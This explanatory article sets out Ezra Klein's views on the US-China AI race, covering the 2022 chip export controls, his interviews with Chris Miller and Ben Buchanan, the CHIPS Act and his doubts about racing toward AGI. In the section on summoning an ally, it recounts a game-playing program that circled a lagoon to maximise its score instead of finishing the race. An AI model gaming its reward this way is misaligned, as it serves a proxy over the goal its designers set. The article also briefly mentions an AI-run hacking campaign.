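# Ezra Klein on the US-China AI race and the case for export controls

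## Klein, AI chips and the American controls on selling them to China

Ezra Klein is an American journalist who writes a column for The New York Times and hosts *The Ezra Klein Show*, an interview podcast. Since early 2023 he has often discussed the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. He accepts much of the national-security case for staying ahead, and he does not oppose limits on selling advanced chips to China. But he doubts that a race is a safe way to build a technology nobody understands well. The limits on chip sales, usually called chip controls, took effect in October 2022. They are the most concrete policy to come out of the contest, and listeners need some knowledge of them to follow much of the argument on his show.

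Klein began as a blogger, became a columnist and editor at The Washington Post and co-founded Vox, according to The New Yorker's *Ezra Klein’s Big-Tent Vision of the Democratic Party* (2025). Axios' *How Ezra Klein's power play is guiding Democrats* (2025) reports that he privately briefed Senate Democrats at their summer retreat in 2025 and spoke that year with possible presidential candidates, including Kamala Harris and Gavin Newsom. Senate Democratic officials told Axios that his September column urging a government shutdown influenced the senators who then forced one. None of these examples concerns AI, and the Democrats have been out of the White House since January 2025. They show that people who may one day set chip policy listen to him, but not that he has changed it.

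### Why a few firms matter so much

In *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World*, Klein (2023) discussed the subject with Chris Miller, a Tufts University historian who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry. The episode came out in April 2023, six months after the controls. Klein said that China and AI, the two themes then dominating his show, were both stories about who controls semiconductors. Before reading Miller's book, he had not understood that anyone really could control them.

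Training an AI model takes large amounts of data and compute, the processing power that advanced chips supply. Most of that power comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers invented them to draw computer graphics, but the mathematics they perform also suits AI training. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips used for training and depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make them. By Miller's figures, TSMC produces about 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors and Samsung in South Korea makes the other 10 percent. Miller put Intel a generation or two behind both.

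TSMC's position owes a lot to a decision its founder, Morris Chang, made in 1987. Chip companies at the time designed and manufactured their own products. Chang promised that TSMC would only manufacture, so that it would never compete with its customers, and Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm all came to use it. Volume then led to more volume, because a manufacturer collects data from every chip it produces and uses the data to improve the next ones. A newcomer has neither the scale nor the experience that comes with it. Miller expected TSMC, Samsung and Intel to remain the only firms near the leading edge for at least another five years.

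TSMC in turn depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. Chipmakers lay out transistors by projecting a pattern of light onto silicon, like a microscope in reverse. Visible light has a wavelength of several hundred nanometers (billionths of a meter), far too broad to draw the features of a modern chip. Scientists therefore spent decades developing extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses much shorter wavelengths. Each machine costs about $150 million and takes several airplanes to move. Its laser alone has 457,329 parts, and Miller said that the explosion inside the machine reaches 40 or 50 times the temperature of the sun's surface.

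Klein compared chips to oil, as people often do, but he also read out a passage in which Miller explains where the comparison misleads. A country can buy oil from many sellers, whereas chip production depends on a series of choke points, steps that so few firms can perform that a government can block them. These choke points exist in tools, chemicals and software as well as manufacturing. China spends more on importing chips than on importing oil. Beijing has put billions of dollars a year into domestic production since 2014, but Miller said that the chips China does make are made almost exclusively with imported machine tools.

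Klein asked Miller to explain "weaponized interdependence," a phrase that *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) popularized. Miller said that governments with a privileged position in a network have used it to cut out or punish their competitors, although many people had expected trade to produce peace by giving countries a reason to cooperate. The United States has such a position in finance and data traffic, and increasingly in semiconductors, where the other key suppliers are in friendly places such as Taiwan and Japan. According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use such a position to monitor what passes through the network or to deny an adversary access, as chip controls do.

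The arrangement also leaves the United States exposed. Miller said that suddenly losing TSMC would delay phones, cars and dishwashers for lack of parts, and he compared the disruption to the Great Depression. Taiwan's government calls its chip industry a "Silicon Shield," on the theory that nobody would risk a war that destroyed it. Miller thought this might be true, but his research left him more worried than before.

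### The October 2022 rules

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set out the new policy on October 7, 2022. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes two main parts. One restricts sales to China of advanced computing chips and of goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. The other restricts equipment for making advanced chips and limits the help Americans may give to Chinese factories that make such chips.

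The US government restricted chips that met both of two performance conditions. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, lists these as performing 300 trillion operations per second or more and exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Including it as a condition left China free to buy powerful chips for single machines such as game consoles. Sellers need a license for chips that meet both conditions, and officials told them to presume the answer would be no, so the licensing rule is a ban in practice.

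The thresholds for chipmaking tools depend on what a factory produces. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the threshold is set at the manufacturing generations that the industry calls 16 and 14 nanometers. Two other thresholds cover memory chips. Chinese-owned factories above these thresholds face the same presumption of denial, while the Bureau of Industry and Security decides case by case on factories that multinationals own.

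News of the chip restrictions had come out in September, before the rest of the package, and critics pointed out that they might help Chinese chip designers. Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China by one estimate, and if it could no longer sell there, its revenue would go to Chinese designers who had never had enough customers to catch up. CSIS accepts this reasoning but argues that the October package addresses the problem by restricting chipmaking as well. Chinese designers might win the orders, but they would struggle to get the chips made. Factories in China could not buy the tools, and factories elsewhere, such as in Taiwan, could not take the work, because Washington claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology. The package also restricted the components China would need to build its own chipmaking tools.

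Miller expected the restrictions on tools to have an effect sooner than the ban on AI chips. He told Klein that the tool restrictions were already causing "pretty substantial challenges" for the most advanced Chinese manufacturers, and that Japan and the Netherlands were bringing in roughly similar controls. China still had a large stock of AI chips imported before the rules, so he expected the chip ban to have no effect for a couple of years, until other countries built their next generation of data centers, or the one after that, and China could not. Then he thought "some differential" would open up in how easily each side could train AI systems. Miller predicted only that Chinese developers would find training harder, not that they would have to stop, and the earliest fair test of that prediction would come around 2025.

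Nvidia got around the chip threshold almost at once by cutting the connection speed of its best chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the slower versions in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2023 the government closed that gap by counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, and put 140 more Chinese entities on its restricted list. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with quotas for most countries. *AI Diffusion Framework* (Allen and Schwartz, 2025) describes the rule as largely an attempt to stop smugglers from moving chips into China. The Trump administration rescinded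 the rule within months and has both tightened and loosened the controls since.

### Three stages of American policy

Klein's main contribution to the conversation with Miller was to divide this history into three stages by motive: punishing theft, avoiding dependence, and slowing China down.

Miller's example of export controls used as punishment is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company that wanted to make memory chips. He says engineers at the Taiwanese site of Micron, an American chipmaker, took internal documents to Fujian Jinhua. Micron sued in China, where the courts ruled for the Chinese company. Earlier administrations would then have brought a trade case or made a diplomatic complaint, but Trump's officials barred Fujian Jinhua from buying American machine tools, and Miller says it went out of business overnight. Klein asked whether the ban was right, and Miller said yes, since the legal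 route had failed. Klein called it "pretty clear-cut" that China had repeatedly done something wrong.

Huawei, the telecommunications company, illustrates the second motive. American officials feared that its equipment would create security risks in 5G phone networks. Klein added that even if engineers could remove those risks, Washington did not want to depend on China for such a system. He asked Miller whether this was unfair, and Miller did not object. Klein's explanation is slightly too simple, because a government can avoid relying on Huawei by not buying from it. The first Trump administration also cut off the company's supply of chips and, according to Miller, forced it to give up entire lines of business. Such measures weaken a competitor even if Americans would never have bought its products. Miller recalled that the results impressed and even surprised American policymakers, which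 helps explain why the next administration also restricted chip supplies.

Klein said that with the 2022 rules, the message to China became "we actually want to slow down your advance." Washington did not want China's chip industry to approach equality with America's, and it would use the supply chain to prevent that. Miller agreed that this was a "very zero-sum view of the world" and traced it to the growth of AI. He said Biden's officials could not predict how the technology would develop, but they could not imagine it without vast military and intelligence uses, and they knew it would be trained on American chips.

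Unlike the earlier stages, this one does not depend on anything a Chinese company has done. Fujian Jinhua could in principle have avoided its punishment by not taking Micron's documents. A Chinese firm that has stolen nothing and sells nothing in America still cannot buy a chip above the threshold, and by CSIS's reading neither can an American company that runs a data center in China. The policy has no obvious end point, because it is aimed at Chinese capability and China cannot satisfy it by behaving better.

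The Biden administration had announced the change of aim three weeks before the rules. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that Washington used to follow a "sliding scale," on which staying a couple of generations ahead was enough, but that for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible." On a sliding scale, officials can allow sales of older chips as newer ones appear, so China stays a fixed distance behind. If the threshold stays fixed, the gap grows with each new generation of chips. The government went further on chipmaking. The rules cut off tools for the 14-nanometer generation, which SMIC, the most advanced Chinese manufacturer of logic chips, had only just begun to mass-produce, eight years after Intel. CSIS concluded that Washington was trying to push China's technology below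 the level it had already reached.

In their October announcement, officials instead cited weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. A defender of the rules could argue, with some justification, that slowing China's civilian industry is a side effect of keeping chips from its army. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end chips to Chinese military supercomputer centers, but the centers kept getting them through shell companies. China's policy of "military-civil fusion," which gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, also makes it harder to tell military buyers from civilian ones. If buyers can evade a narrow ban, a government that wants to stop military use may see no alternative to a broad one. That argument justifies banning sales to everyone in China but not, by itself, seeking the largest possible lead. Sullivan's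 words support Klein's reading better than the official announcement does.

The dates fit his scheme less well. Gregory Allen, who directs AI research at CSIS, said in Allen and Schwartz that every Biden control on AI and chips had an antecedent in Trump's first term. Trump's officials had worked with the Dutch to keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and they put SMIC on the restricted list in December 2020. So the tools existed before 2022, and some of the intent probably did too. Biden's officials added a rule for the whole country and stated the aim openly.

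### Telling Klein's views from his questions

Klein said in WPR's *Journalist Ezra Klein on fact, opinion and when to take yourself out* that his column "is where I tell you what I think," while his podcast is "much more exploratory." A column is good evidence of his position, but an interview needs more care, because he often voices an argument to hear the reply. When he told Miller that "we" want to slow China's advance, he meant the American government, and he never said in that conversation whether he thought the policy was wise. He did give his opinion of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States, arguing at some length that it does little to make them cheaper to run. Sometimes he makes clear that he is speaking for himself, as in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, his 2025 interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on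 AI, where he breaks off to describe "something I find frustrating" in the policy debate.

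## The case for chip controls and for reaching AGI first

*The Government Knows AGI is Coming* came out on March 4, 2025, six weeks after Ben Buchanan left the Biden White House. Klein began by saying that people in AI labs and in government kept telling him artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within two or three years, and that he thought they were right. Buchanan dislikes the term, which he defined as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He expected something close to that within four years but wasn't sure it would fully meet the definition. Klein said that although Americans argue about AI a lot, almost nobody disputes that the United States should reach AGI before China. He thought this aim determined the rest of policy, and he asked Buchanan why the United States should get there first.

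Buchanan was defending his own work when he spoke to Klein. Jordan Schneider interviewed him again in late 2025 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. Buchanan recalled a 2020 article in which he urged the United States to worry less about data and more about computing power. He was one of a handful of officials who brought that view to the White House in 2021 and spent two years getting the chip controls through. He also told Schneider that he now advises several companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and wants tighter controls.

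### What a country gains by being ahead

Buchanan first claimed that very capable AI would bring economic, military and intelligence power. When Klein asked him to describe a world in which China got there first, he gave the examples of intelligence analysis and hacking. Hackers break into networks through flaws in software, and finding good flaws takes rare skill. AI could do some of that work, and Klein added that a government could run many more AI hackers than it could hire human ones. Defenders would benefit too, because programmers could use the same systems to check their code before releasing it. But Buchanan expected a dangerous period in which old systems, such as those that run power grids, would be easy targets. He did not want China to have this capability while the United States lacked it. By the time he spoke to Schneider, he could point to real cases. Google's Big Sleep had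 found serious software flaws, and Anthropic had described a hacking campaign, which it attributed to China, in which AI carried out key parts by itself.

People who knew intelligence analysis had told Klein that governments collect far more data than their analysts can get through, so AI would shift the balance of power more than outsiders realize. Buchanan agreed. He said the United States does not have enough people to look at all its satellite images, but software could go through pictures of shipping lanes and trouble spots and pass the most interesting ones to a human. Klein added that AI would give governments more reason to spy. One more intercepted message is worth little when analysts are the bottleneck, but it is worth more once AI can read everything. Buchanan thought this was basically true, and that it made legal limits on collection more important.

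Neither the hacking example nor the satellite example depends on AGI. Both involve software getting steadily better at things it already does, so they support chip controls even if AGI takes decades. Buchanan made this point to Schneider. He said officials justified the 2022 rules by talking about nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and he thinks those reasons were enough. The examples give less support to the idea that the race has a finish line. If the benefits come gradually, it helps to be ahead at every stage, but neither example shows that the country that reaches AGI first wins something permanent.

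For his second step, Buchanan borrowed from a lesser-known passage of John F. Kennedy's 1962 moon speech at Rice University, about space science having no conscience of its own. Kennedy said that only from a position of preeminence could the United States help decide whether space would be "a sea of peace or a new terrifying theater of war." Buchanan thinks the same is true of AI. He said he was no evangelist for the technology and that its risks were huge, but he wanted the United States to be able to shape its use. He thought this left room for cooperation, and noted that Biden had offered in his executive order on AI to work even with competitors on safety.

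Speaking for himself, Klein accepted much of this. He cited the economist Samuel Hammond's observation that many laws would be extraordinarily restrictive if a government could enforce them perfectly. Legislators wrote them knowing that police officers and inspectors are scarce, and AI could remove that scarcity. Klein found the prospect of such a surveillance state and of endless drone warfare frightening, and said, "I very much get why we don't want China way ahead of us." Later he said he did not want to be naive about the Chinese system or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party, which in his view wants dominance and a Chinese era.

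Buchanan answered with a saying he thought existed in both Russian and Chinese, roughly that heaven is high and the emperor is far away. He meant that even autocracies used to leave people some freedom because the state could not watch everyone in a large country, and that AI could take that freedom away. But Klein had asked mainly about what AI would let the American government do. Buchanan shared some of his discomfort about that, and said the administration had asked the Justice Department to draw up principles for using AI in criminal justice.

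Klein's concession is not enough to justify Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, because a person can dread China being far ahead and still be content with rough equality or a small American lead. Buchanan offered a further argument for that goal when Klein turned to the dangers of racing.

### Spending the lead

A country can lengthen its lead by going faster or by slowing its rival. Going faster tempts companies to skimp on testing. Buchanan said part of the appeal of export controls was that they use a choke point to "differentially slow the Chinese down," so that the United States gains time without rushing. Ideally it would spend that time on safety and on coordination, possibly with China. American labs with a one-year lead could test a new model for six months and still release it first, but with a one-month lead they would have to choose between running those tests and releasing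 it first.

Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026. It wrote that if the United States and its allies stopped evasion of the controls and the copying of American models through their outputs, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would also help efforts to talk to Chinese experts about safety. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from such a policy even if nobody used the lead to improve safety.

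The plan is weak on how the extra time would be used. Chip controls slow Chinese companies but don't stop American companies from racing one another, so a government that wants its labs to use the time carefully needs some way to make them do it. The Biden administration had little power to do that. By Buchanan's own account, nearly everything it asked of the labs was voluntary. The exception was a requirement that the top few share their safety test results, which some chief executives estimated took one employee one day. Trump had already repealed the order that imposed it by the time of the interview. When Buchanan listed limits that Biden had set on the government's own use of AI for national security, Klein pointed out that the Biden administration was no longer in power. Buchanan called that fair but said the new administration had not revoked those limits so far.

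Klein returned to this near the end. He said people tell him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history is two or three years away, but when he asks what to do about it, "things get a little hazy." He allowed that chip controls might be an exception. Buchanan replied that controls were good to impose early because they gained time, and that nobody needed a 14-point plan for 2027 to see this. That is a reasonable defense of the 2022 decision, since it can make sense to gain time before knowing how to use it.

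The case for export controls weakens as time runs out, a point Buchanan made more bluntly to Schneider. Even on the best defense of the policy, he said, a lead in computing power only "buys us time," and a country that wastes it gets "zero points." He divided the competition with China into three parts: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them for national security. Controls help mainly with the first. As a warning, he cited the tank, which the British and French invented during the First World War and the Germans used to overrun much of Europe in the Second.

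That comparison suggests a different use for the lead from the one Buchanan described to Klein. He talked with Klein about safety and coordination, but with Schneider mostly about getting new models into the Pentagon and the spy agencies quickly. A government could try to do both, adopting today's models while the labs take more care over the next ones. But Buchanan wanted fear of being outcompeted to make the agencies move faster, and the same fear makes it harder to persuade anyone to slow down.

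He also told Schneider that he would have made the controls stricter by restricting high-bandwidth memory sooner and using the 2023 measure of chip performance from the start. He said a more aggressive option for chipmaking tools would have been a blanket ban under American rules instead of negotiations with the Dutch and Japanese. He never heard what he considered the best counterargument, that the government could not enforce the policy because the Bureau of Industry and Security has so little money. He rejected it because he thinks the government could build that capacity. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in June 2026, also called compute China's main choke point, but he warned that the American advantage would last only if policy preserved it and that recent policy had been inadequate.

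### Nvidia's complaint

Klein observed that AI companies want the controls and chip companies do not. They differ because the controls hold back the AI companies' Chinese competitors and take customers away from the chip companies. Buchanan first answered that demand was so strong that every advanced AI chip would sell even with the controls. Klein said that Nvidia and investors had disagreed. Buchanan replied that Nvidia's share price had risen tenfold since October 2022.

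This did not satisfy Klein, who said, "I'm not saying we shouldn't do the export controls," but wanted Buchanan to address the strong version of the argument against them. Klein thought Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was not wrong that a ban on selling the best chips to China must reduce the company's market in the long run. Buchanan conceded that a bigger market would let Nvidia charge more, but said the chips mattered so much to national security that the trade-off was worth it. He added that Nvidia had done very well regardless.

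The share price is poor evidence, because it might have risen further without the controls. Buchanan's point about demand is better. While chips are scarce, another customer will buy any chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China, so the company loses some pricing power but not the sale. This holds only while the shortage lasts. The controls had not hurt Nvidia much by November 2026, when it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 percent in a year. The company expected about $130 billion in the next quarter. That forecast assumed no sales of data-center computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia can clearly prosper without those sales, though Huang could still correctly say that it would earn more with them.

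Others argue that the commercial case for selling chips to China applies to the country as well as to Nvidia. Brookings' *If Superintelligence Isn't Imminent, the Trump Administration May Be Right* defends Trump's December 2025 decision, which Sullivan called "nuts," to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. It argues that strict controls may not work and needlessly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. But the argument relies on the claim that AI progress had reached a plateau, and progress in 2026 has made that claim out of date. Even a plateau would not have removed the older worries about weapons and codes. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) disputes another part of the commercial case, the White House's hope that foreign buyers of American chips will keep using American software. It traces that hope to the contest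 over 5G networks and says it is based on a misunderstanding of how AI works.

### Building chips at home

Controls limit what China can buy, but they leave the United States dependent on factories in Taiwan. The CHIPS Act was meant to reduce that dependence by offering $39 billion to companies that build chip factories in America. In *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism*, Klein (2023) supported the goal and said he was thrilled to see industrial policy return, but he criticized how the Biden administration pursued it.

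The column starts with an apartment building for homeless people in San Francisco. Its developers finished it in three years for under $400,000 a unit, while similar projects often took six years or more and cost $600,000 to $700,000. They managed this largely because private donors paid for the building, which freed them from rules that come with public money. Klein uses "everything-bagel liberalism" to mean the habit of adding worthy goals to a project until it struggles to achieve the main one.

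He saw the same habit in the Commerce Department's guidelines for chip subsidies. The department asked companies for child care plans, environmental plans and efforts to bring more women into construction. It also suggested splitting supply contracts so that small and minority-owned firms could compete for them. The industry's trade association estimated that a factory cost about 30 percent more to build and run over ten years in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. Klein warned that the association was lobbying for subsidies, but he also cited reporting that TSMC's construction costs in Arizona could be at least four times those in Taiwan.

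Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told Klein the conditions were mostly "nudges" that would help the projects succeed. Construction had almost no unemployed workers, she said, so companies would need to recruit women and think about child care. She expected innovation to lower costs, and the law provided $11 billion for research. Klein doubted this, writing that America had stayed strong in chip research while losing its factories to cheaper competitors, who then learned things on the factory floor that Americans did not. He wanted faster environmental reviews and easier immigration for skilled chip workers. Raimondo liked both ideas but said Congress would have to act.

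When Klein raised the same criticism with Miller that spring, Miller partly agreed. He had no doubt the subsidies would produce factories in the short run, since companies will build if someone pays them to. He was less sure the companies would keep investing afterward, and he did not expect Congress to pay for a second round. But he pointed out that many of the conditions were preferences rather than requirements, and that the Commerce Department seemed willing to be flexible about them.

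Klein repeated the criticism in *Abundance*, his 2025 book with Derek Thompson. Washington Monthly's *In Defense of Everything Bagel Liberalism* (2025) replied that the conditions had put off very few companies. About 600 had expressed interest, asking for $70 billion in all. TSMC's plant in Phoenix was running, with a higher share of usable chips than its plants in Taiwan. Micron was building a day care center across from its Idaho headquarters because it needed workers. The administration also favored applicants whose state and local governments had promised quick permits. Klein had reported this in 2023, but the article pointed out that the book left it out.

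This is good evidence against the fear that the conditions would scare companies away. Klein himself had written that he was not predicting failure because of a child care mandate. The same evidence is weaker on cost. The number of companies seeking subsidies shows that they want the money, and the high yield shows that the Phoenix plant works, but neither shows that an American factory can compete on price without help. That will become clearer when chipmakers decide whether to build their next American factories without a grant.

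## Klein's doubts about racing China

Klein was uneasy about the race two years before he questioned Buchanan. *This Changes Everything* (Klein, 2023) described AI developers in the San Francisco Bay Area who were building something they did not understand and sometimes feared. In a 2022 survey, AI experts gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that people would lose control of advanced AI, causing human extinction or something about as bad. Klein often asked developers why they carried on, and when pressed, many said they felt a responsibility to bring this new form of intelligence into the world.

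He also blamed competition. The big technology companies were racing each other, as were the United States and China, so the idea of going slower had "come to seem childish." If one country paused, the others would push harder. Klein thought this reasoning was self-reinforcing, because people treat the race as inevitable and then use that to justify going faster. He wanted humanity either to adapt much more quickly or to make "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow development. He did not explain who would enforce that decision or why China would join it.

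Five weeks later, Klein was no longer sure there was a race with China at all. In *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them* (2023), another New York Times column, he reported that people in the industry kept telling him they wanted regulation because no company could slow down alone without becoming irrelevant. China had just proposed rules for generative AI that Klein found much stricter than anything the United States or Europe was considering. Everything a system produced would have to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and contain no false information, which developers could not guarantee for any powerful model. "Predictable A.I. is, for now, weaker A.I.," Klein wrote, and he concluded that Beijing would cripple general AI to get systems that served the state more reliably.

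The draft was more mixed than Klein suggested. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, found that it combined privacy and transparency requirements resembling principles that democracies promote with an obvious intention to strengthen government control. In Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, the writer Robert Wright agreed with Klein that China was being cautious in some ways, but he suspected that Beijing wanted to control research centrally rather than slow it down. He thought this control would probably slow research anyway. He also wrote that America will have lost if it rushes ahead and falls into chaos while China watches and stays stable.

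Klein soon stopped relying on the draft regulation, which was weak evidence of how fast China would move. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, he wrote in a column (quoted at length in asator's *Ezra Klein und sein KI-Moment*) that China's AI capabilities were real and that the contest for superiority would override calls for caution. He no longer claimed that there might be no race, but he still thought racing was dangerous.

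Some China specialists still doubt that "race" is the right word. Kyle Chan of Brookings said on Ross Douthat's podcast (*China's Not the Problem. We Are*, The New York Times) that the two countries have very different goals for AI. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Chan said the idea of a race flattens everything. David Edelman, who appeared with him, thought China had a real political and economic drive to race, but that in America the word was more of a rationalization for policy.

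Klein's April column also pointed out a weakness in the export controls. The easiest way for China to catch up, he wrote, was to steal American work, so it was "ridiculous" to block chip sales while merely hoping that every 26-year-old engineer at OpenAI followed good security practices. When he asked Buchanan about this in 2025, Buchanan said he worried both about hackers and about what people reveal in conversation, because people at the right San Francisco house party talk about techniques that have tremendous value. The Biden administration had offered to help the labs with security in October 2024, but it had little time left to follow through.

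### Slowing down by raising the standard

Klein ended the April column by telling regulators not to fear imperfect rules that slow a young industry. Later in 2023, he explained what sort of rules he meant in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He thought "We're going to slow you down" was a losing political position, but that a government could win by requiring companies to meet some standard before they release a product, and that the work of meeting it would slow them down.

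Klein's main example was interpretability, the ability to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. He thought Congress could win a fight for a standard so strict that it would make the major systems of the time illegal, because their developers did not know how to meet it. He admitted that the example might be too difficult to be practical. Klein also wanted AI developers to be liable for harms they could reasonably have predicted, just as a microwave manufacturer is responsible if the microwave explodes but not if somebody hits a person with it. Liability would give developers a reason to test more before a release. He was less confident about outside audits, because he had talked to some of the auditors and doubted that they understood the models well enough.

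When the conversation turned to other countries, Klein spoke of the AI race "to the extent it is a race." Wiblin asked whether national security officials would step in once models became clearly dangerous. Klein feared they might step in to get "the most of it," as governments had done with nuclear weapons. He also had trouble imagining an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Uranium is hard to get and enrich, and everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. He asked whether other countries would bomb Brazil if it wanted to build a powerful AI system and give it some role in national defense.

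That left his plan without a way to restrain Chinese companies that sell only in China. An American release standard would not bind them, and Klein had just explained why he doubted an international body could. In April he could at least say that Beijing was restricting its own companies. Once he no longer believed that, he needed another answer to people who ask what happens if only America slows down. Chip controls are one possible answer, since they slow Chinese developers whether or not Beijing agrees, and this may be part of the reason he never opposed them.

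### Summoning an ally

In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein told Buchanan that developing AGI was like summoning an "almost interplanetary ally." He said the United States and China were competing to make this alliance, but neither understood the ally or what it would mean to let it into all their systems and planning. As Klein understood it, every government working seriously on AI expected to make faster and better decisions by leaving more of them to machines, and each was hurrying to do so because it feared a rival would do it first.

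Klein's 2023 column gave an example of how such a system can go wrong. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for a high score, assuming that it would try to finish the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets over and over. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it got the highest scores. That does no harm in a game, but an army that gives a system a badly chosen goal may not discover the mistake until the system has acted.

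Klein thought there might be a historic danger in AI maturing just as the United States and China were in a contest like a "Thucydides trap," the claimed tendency of a rising power and an established one to slide toward war. The term comes from the ancient Greek historian Thucydides' account of Athens and Sparta.

Buchanan said he shared much of this discomfort and pointed to his plan to use the US lead to work on safety, and to Biden's limits on military AI. His reply addresses the worry about speed better than the worry about handing over decisions. Even a commander with a better model than the enemy's has a reason to let it act on its own if waiting for a human would lose time in a battle.

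By December 2025 Klein was describing a gradual danger. In *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025), an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*, he said it was "extremely possible" that people would hand over their autonomy through many small decisions, each rational, until within a few decades they no longer understood the systems running much of society. He did not believe in scenarios where an AI rapidly improves itself and takes over. If he is right, a lead of a year or two helps less than Buchanan hoped. It can allow more testing of the next model, but it does not change the incentives behind those small decisions.

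### Does choking off chips make China a fiercer rival?

Klein's second objection was that the United States might be creating the rival it feared through its own policy. He conceded that "maybe there's nothing you can do about this," but he thought it "pretty damn antagonistic" to cut the other biggest country off from the chips it needs for the central technology of the next era.

Buchanan disagreed, saying that refusing to sell China the world's most advanced technology was not a declaration of war, or even of a cold war. Klein asked whether the Chinese had understood it that way. Buchanan brought up his academic research on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. He said it was about how nations misunderstand each other, and that he was sure there was some misunderstanding in this case.

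Klein said of the Chinese, "I don't think they do misunderstand us." He knew that Sullivan and Biden preferred to speak of strategic competition rather than a new cold war. But Buchanan had just agreed that the dominant aim of American policy was to reach AGI before China, and Klein thought Beijing could see that too. Buchanan conceded that the Chinese probably saw it that way "to some degree." He added that the administration had also set up a dialogue on AI, and that he had flown to Geneva to talk to Chinese officials about safety. He did not regret the export controls "for a second."

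Klein had the stronger argument in this exchange. Sullivan had said publicly that he wanted the largest possible lead in advanced chips, so a Chinese official who took him at his word would have understood him correctly. American officials could not reassure China by explaining themselves further. Talks can still help, since both governments may want to avoid an accident, but they can't remove the conflict over who leads.

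Beijing was spending billions on its own chip industry years before the 2022 export controls, so the controls didn't necessarily make China compete harder. They may have added urgency to an existing policy, but neither man offered evidence of how much.

### A two-by-two illustration

Game theory can show how both men might be right. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 4 points, arriving together is worth 2 points each, and coming second is worth nothing. Each country either takes care or rushes. In an even race, a country that rushes beats one that takes care. Each country that rushes also lowers both countries' scores by 1 point, because an accident could hurt everyone.

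| Illustration: an even race (US points, Chinese points) | China takes care | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States takes care** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **United States rushes** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets one more point by rushing than by taking care, and the same is true for China. So both rush and get 0 points, although each would get 2 if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to what Klein described in March 2023.

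If chip controls give the United States a solid lead, China can win only if it rushes while the United States takes care, and even then its chance is one in five. The United States then does better by taking care whatever China does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if China takes care, and an average of 2.2 instead of 2 if China rushes. China also does worse by rushing, because it gives up 1 point for a one-in-five chance of 4 points, an average gain of only 0.8. So both countries take care, as Buchanan hoped.

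Klein's objection changes only the value China places on coming second, which may fall from 0 to −4 if the controls convince Beijing that second place means living at the mercy of a hostile power. Winning would then be 8 points better for China than coming second, and a one-in-five chance of that gain is worth 1.6 points, more than China loses by rushing. China therefore rushes, although its chance of winning has not improved. The United States should still take care in this example, but its average score falls from 4 to 2.2. If China's chance rose above one in four, the United States would do better to rush as well.

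The harm from an accident matters just as much. If each country's rushing took 3 points from both of them, neither would gain by rushing, even in a close race. A leader who races must therefore think the danger is smaller than that or comes mostly from the other side's AI.

Safety measures may also slow the United States less than the table implies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If so, the United States could adopt the kind of standards Klein wants and stay ahead. That argument depends on the compute advantage lasting, and the chip controls are meant to preserve it.

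### Few policies for a huge change

Klein complained most strongly about vague answers on jobs. He expected AI to hit some workers early, such as marketing graduates, and asked what plans the White House had made. Buchanan said officials had talked to economists, but any serious response would need Congress, so those talks were "more of an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise." Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises, and that Trump was president in large part because the country had mishandled the earlier disruption from trade with China.

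Buchanan defended the lack of a plan as intellectual humility, arguing that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He said his team had built institutions that its successors could use, including the AI Safety Institute, which tested models with the companies' consent. The new administration would have to decide whether to make the testing mandatory.

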